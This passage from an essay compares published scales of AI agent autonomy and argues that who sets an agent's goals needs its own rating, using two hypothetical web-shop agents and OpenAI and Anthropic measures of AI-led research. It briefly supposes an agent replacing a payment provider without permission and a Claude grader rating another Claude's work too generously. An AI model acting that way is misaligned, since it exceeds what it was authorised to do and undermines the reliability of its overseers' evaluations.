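One party can also choose a task while another answers for it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level", which limits an agent to what its organisation is prepared to be accountable for, even if the agent could do more. The levels run from "hands on" to "mind off". Towards the top, the organisation stops supervising the agent as it runs and relies on rules set in advance, then finally on delegated authority. On this approach, the company answers for the maintenance agent's upgrade because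 it delegated the choice. An investigator would need to know about that delegation, and a level that ignores goals wouldn't record it.

### Three objections to leaving goals out

A request to a software agent is vaguer than a destination, which usually identifies one place, so the agent has to settle part of the goal itself in almost every job. A scale without goal-setting would leave out this part of the agent's work.

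The best reply is to treat the precision of the request as one of the agent's operating conditions. Its maker could state that the level applies only to requests that name a version, a deadline and an acceptable rate of failed payments. A vaguer request would then fall outside the operational design domain (ODD), and the agent would have to ask for the missing details before starting. This deals with gaps that somebody can spot in advance, but not with those that appear halfway through the task, as when the new version turns out to drop a payment method.

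In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on a language model for mathematics and search, nine of the main contributors rated how far AI had taken over each of 11 kinds of work on the project. At L4 on their five-level scale, AI plans, executes and iterates by itself within objectives and constraints that people have set. The team agreed on L4 for running experiments and for deployment, but only L2 for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm. Just one of the 99 ratings was L5.

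Design usually starts from a vaguer goal than deployment, so these ratings are consistent with agents doing less on their own when the goal is vague. But design may just be harder, and the contributors were rating their own project.

**Some agents already choose their tasks.** Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes its next task, such as making a stone pickaxe, based on what the player is carrying and what is nearby. When the researchers replaced these proposals with random ones, the agent discovered 93% fewer items. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, picks topics partly from the user's earlier chats and researches them overnight. A scale that left out goal-setting would ignore this part of what both systems do.

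Someone who wants to exclude goals can reply that people still set the purpose. Wang and colleagues wanted Voyager to discover as many different things as possible, and Pulse is supposed to be useful to its user. The reply works well if the purpose is narrow. An instruction to keep software up to date might leave the maintenance agent a few dozen possible tasks. But an instruction to increase the shop's profits would let an agent change prices, drop suppliers or start selling furniture, so the company could predict very little of what the agent will do from its purpose.

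If the scale leaves out goal-setting, an assistant that only upgrades payments libraries could get the same level as an agent that directs itself. Under J3016, the campus shuttle and the concert taxi can likewise share a level, and a buyer already has to look up a vehicle's ODD as well as its level.

This is a reasonable defence, but it requires the maker to publish the missing information somewhere. A taxi company knows that it bought software to choose destinations, but the web shop might buy an agent to upgrade libraries and learn only when the agent's first project goes live that it also starts projects.

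### How published scales treat goals

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, includes an early scale of this kind, on which AI goes from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Goals first appear at the collaborator level, where the person and the AI coordinate them as well as tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, notes that Morris and colleagues expect higher autonomy to become possible as capabilities improve, whereas Feng and his coauthors don't link autonomy to capability.

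Feng and his coauthors name their levels after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels for rating risk inside companies. It describes an operator as directing every action and a collaborator as planning and acting together with the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads, an approver gives permission only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. An engineer could be an observer for both of the web shop's agents, so both would be at the top level.

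In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues use a scale on which higher levels mean less input from the user and less code from the developer. An agent would probably rank higher if it picked its own tasks or if it stopped asking for approval, since either change reduces the user's input. Its level wouldn't show which of the two had changed.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) comes closer to treating goal-setting separately. Its autonomy levels run from performing a single automated task to performing all tasks without oversight or control, and it rates goal complexity apart from autonomy. But goal complexity is how demanding a goal is, regardless of who chose it. The maintenance agent might choose an easy goal, such as spending a week correcting spelling mistakes, while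 the payments agent pursues a much harder goal that the company gave it.

Goal-setting can easily end up in an autonomy scale even when goals have their own rating. The older scheme in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also rates autonomy and goal complexity separately, but its highest autonomy level is an agent that can act "independently on intrinsic motivation", with humans and artificial general intelligence as the examples. The autonomy rating therefore still gives information about where the agent's goals come from.

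Three scales from 2026 draw more directly on automation research. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts J3016's six levels for software that manages and analyses data. At L2 the agent runs procedures inside a process that people have organised, and at L4 it no longer needs supervision or explicit instructions. A Level 4 vehicle in J3016 also drives without supervision, but it still has to be given a destination.

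*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) borrows more of J3016's structure. The range of situations in which a policy is valid corresponds to the ODD, and restoring a stable state corresponds to the fallback to a minimal risk condition. Unlike J3016, it also separates levels by how critical the system's acts are. At Level 3 the system carries out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and at Level 4 it carries out highly critical ones too, within a bounded domain. Choosing goals is not among the criteria, so the kinds of change each web-shop agent may make would determine its level.

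*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) links its five levels to Sheridan and Verplank's older scale. It considers separately who executes tasks, who breaks them down, who starts them and who may change the way people and AI work together. This list is useful because it includes starting tasks, the function that distinguishes the maintenance agent from the payments agent. But the paper then combines the four functions into five levels, which are too few to give every combination its own level.

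| Scale | What changes as the level rises | How it treats goals |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | AI's role, from tool to agent | Person and AI coordinate goals at the collaborator level |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | The user's role, from operator to observer | The example keeps the user's request constant |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Less user input and less code from developers | Mixed with other kinds of input |
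| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | More tasks, with less oversight | A separate rating for complexity |
| *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* | More independent action | A separate rating for complexity, but motivation defines the top autonomy level |
| *Data Agents* | Less supervision and instruction | No explicit instructions needed at L4 |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | More critical acts without a person's decision | Not a criterion |
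| *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* | More authority for AI | Who starts a task is one part of the level |

The scales disagree partly because their makers want to know different things. A company deciding how many engineers to put on night duty needs to know the user's role. A regulator worried about loss of control may care more about who chose the task.

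### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

In September 2026 both companies published measures of how much of their own research AI performs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people "still set our research priorities". According to the company, people also choose which ideas and findings to follow up, and they make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or deploying a system.

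OpenAI's definition resembles J3016's boundary in that people set the goals, but people also still do some of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An intervention could be a correction to faulty code or a change in what the researcher wanted. By J3016's reasoning, only the correction would affect the level, but the published figure counts both kinds together.

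OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' text by type of research work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a researcher or an agent can choose in one sentence a direction that takes thousands of lines of code to test.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". That share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The term "leads" comes from a scale that Epoch AI, a research organisation, proposed in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) for tracking the automation of AI research task by task. O\*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs.

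The scale runs from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and a person still makes the decisions and puts the parts together. At 4, labeled "leads", AI completes most of the task from start to finish after a "high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At 5, AI works with little or no human involvement, and Anthropic reported no work at that level.

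"Leads" therefore doesn't include choosing the question, because somebody else has to ask it. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model's mathematics scores have fallen. Claude runs the experiments, the researcher corrects it twice, and she approves its explanation. Claude has led the task, although the researcher chose it. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at level 5 would identify the problem itself, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, so the top level adds goal-setting to unsupervised work. Epoch AI doesn't say in its own short description whether working "end to end" begins with finding the problem.

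The index can also count choosing as a task in its own right. Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks has a category for deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. If the researcher asks Claude which of ten experiments to run next and approves its recommendation, Claude has led a task that consists of choosing. So a laboratory could report the same percentage whether its AI mostly wrote code or mostly planned research. Outsiders would learn more from separate percentages for deciding, designing and building.

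According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The second model might share the first one's misunderstandings or rate another Claude's work too generously. The report also compares the scale to the levels of driving automation. This comparison is misleading because even the highest driving level leaves out goal-setting.

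Other figures suggest people remain closely involved. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. But an agent might be waiting for a new goal, an approval or a person who is away, so we can't tell from the 80% figure who sets the goals.

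In November, METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said one of the review's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Such a contribution could be a brilliant answer to a question somebody else posed, so this too is only indirect evidence about goal-setting.

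Benchmarks usually supply the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Even a perfect score doesn't measure whether a model can pick a question worth studying.

### Three designs for two agents

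To compare the designs, suppose the payments agent and the maintenance agent are equally good at upgrades. Both watch for events, check their own work and restore the old library if something goes wrong, so no engineer has to supervise them. Both work only on code that has thorough tests and a staging copy.

If the scale excludes goals, both agents are at the equivalent of Level 4. That rating is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether she can sleep during an upgrade, but it doesn't help her manager, who wants to know whether one could start without anyone asking for it.

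If the scale adds goal-setting as a higher level, the payments agent stays at Level 4 and the maintenance agent is hard to place. ISO/IEC 22989 has this kind of order, with autonomy above full automation. Suppose a new Level 6 is for agents that choose their own tasks. On a cumulative scale, a Level 6 agent should also meet the conditions for Level 5 and work without an ODD. The maintenance agent doesn't, since it can handle only one shop's well-tested code. Level 6 would therefore exaggerate what it can do, but Level 4 wouldn't show that it chooses its own tasks.

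The problem is general, because choosing a task can be easier than doing it. A simple program can pick the oldest library on a list every Monday and leave the whole upgrade to an engineer. Ranking this program above the payments agent would be odd.

Higher levels have the advantage of drawing attention to a risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people give up control, and a regulator may want a single number that rises when an agent begins to choose its own work. But a high level also sounds like an achievement, so developers might add task selection to an agent just to advertise a higher level.

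The remaining design keeps the level and records goal-setting on a second axis. It could have four positions:

- A person gives the agent each task.
- The agent proposes tasks and a person approves them.
- The agent chooses tasks within a purpose that a person has set.
- The agent can change the purpose.

The payments agent and the maintenance agent would both be at Level 4, but they would differ on the second axis because a person gives the payments agent its tasks, while the maintenance agent chooses its own within a set purpose. The program that picks the oldest library would be at Level 0 but would have the same position as the maintenance agent on the second axis. The engineer can read the level, and her manager can read the second axis.

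Like J3016's levels, the position should record what the maker designed and the company authorised. If the payments agent replaces the payment provider without permission, it has malfunctioned, and its position stays the same. Otherwise, an agent that overstepped its limits would get a new classification even though it needed repair.

The second axis has its own drawbacks. Two ratings are harder to remember than one, and advertisers might quote only the more impressive one. The boundaries between positions on the axis are also unclear. An agent that picks the library's version has settled part of the goal even though a person gave it the task, and "keep the shop running well" might be a purpose or a very vague task. The maker could reduce the uncertainty by listing the decisions the agent may make without asking. For the payments agent, the list might include which version to use and when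 to release it, but not whether to accept the loss of a payment method.
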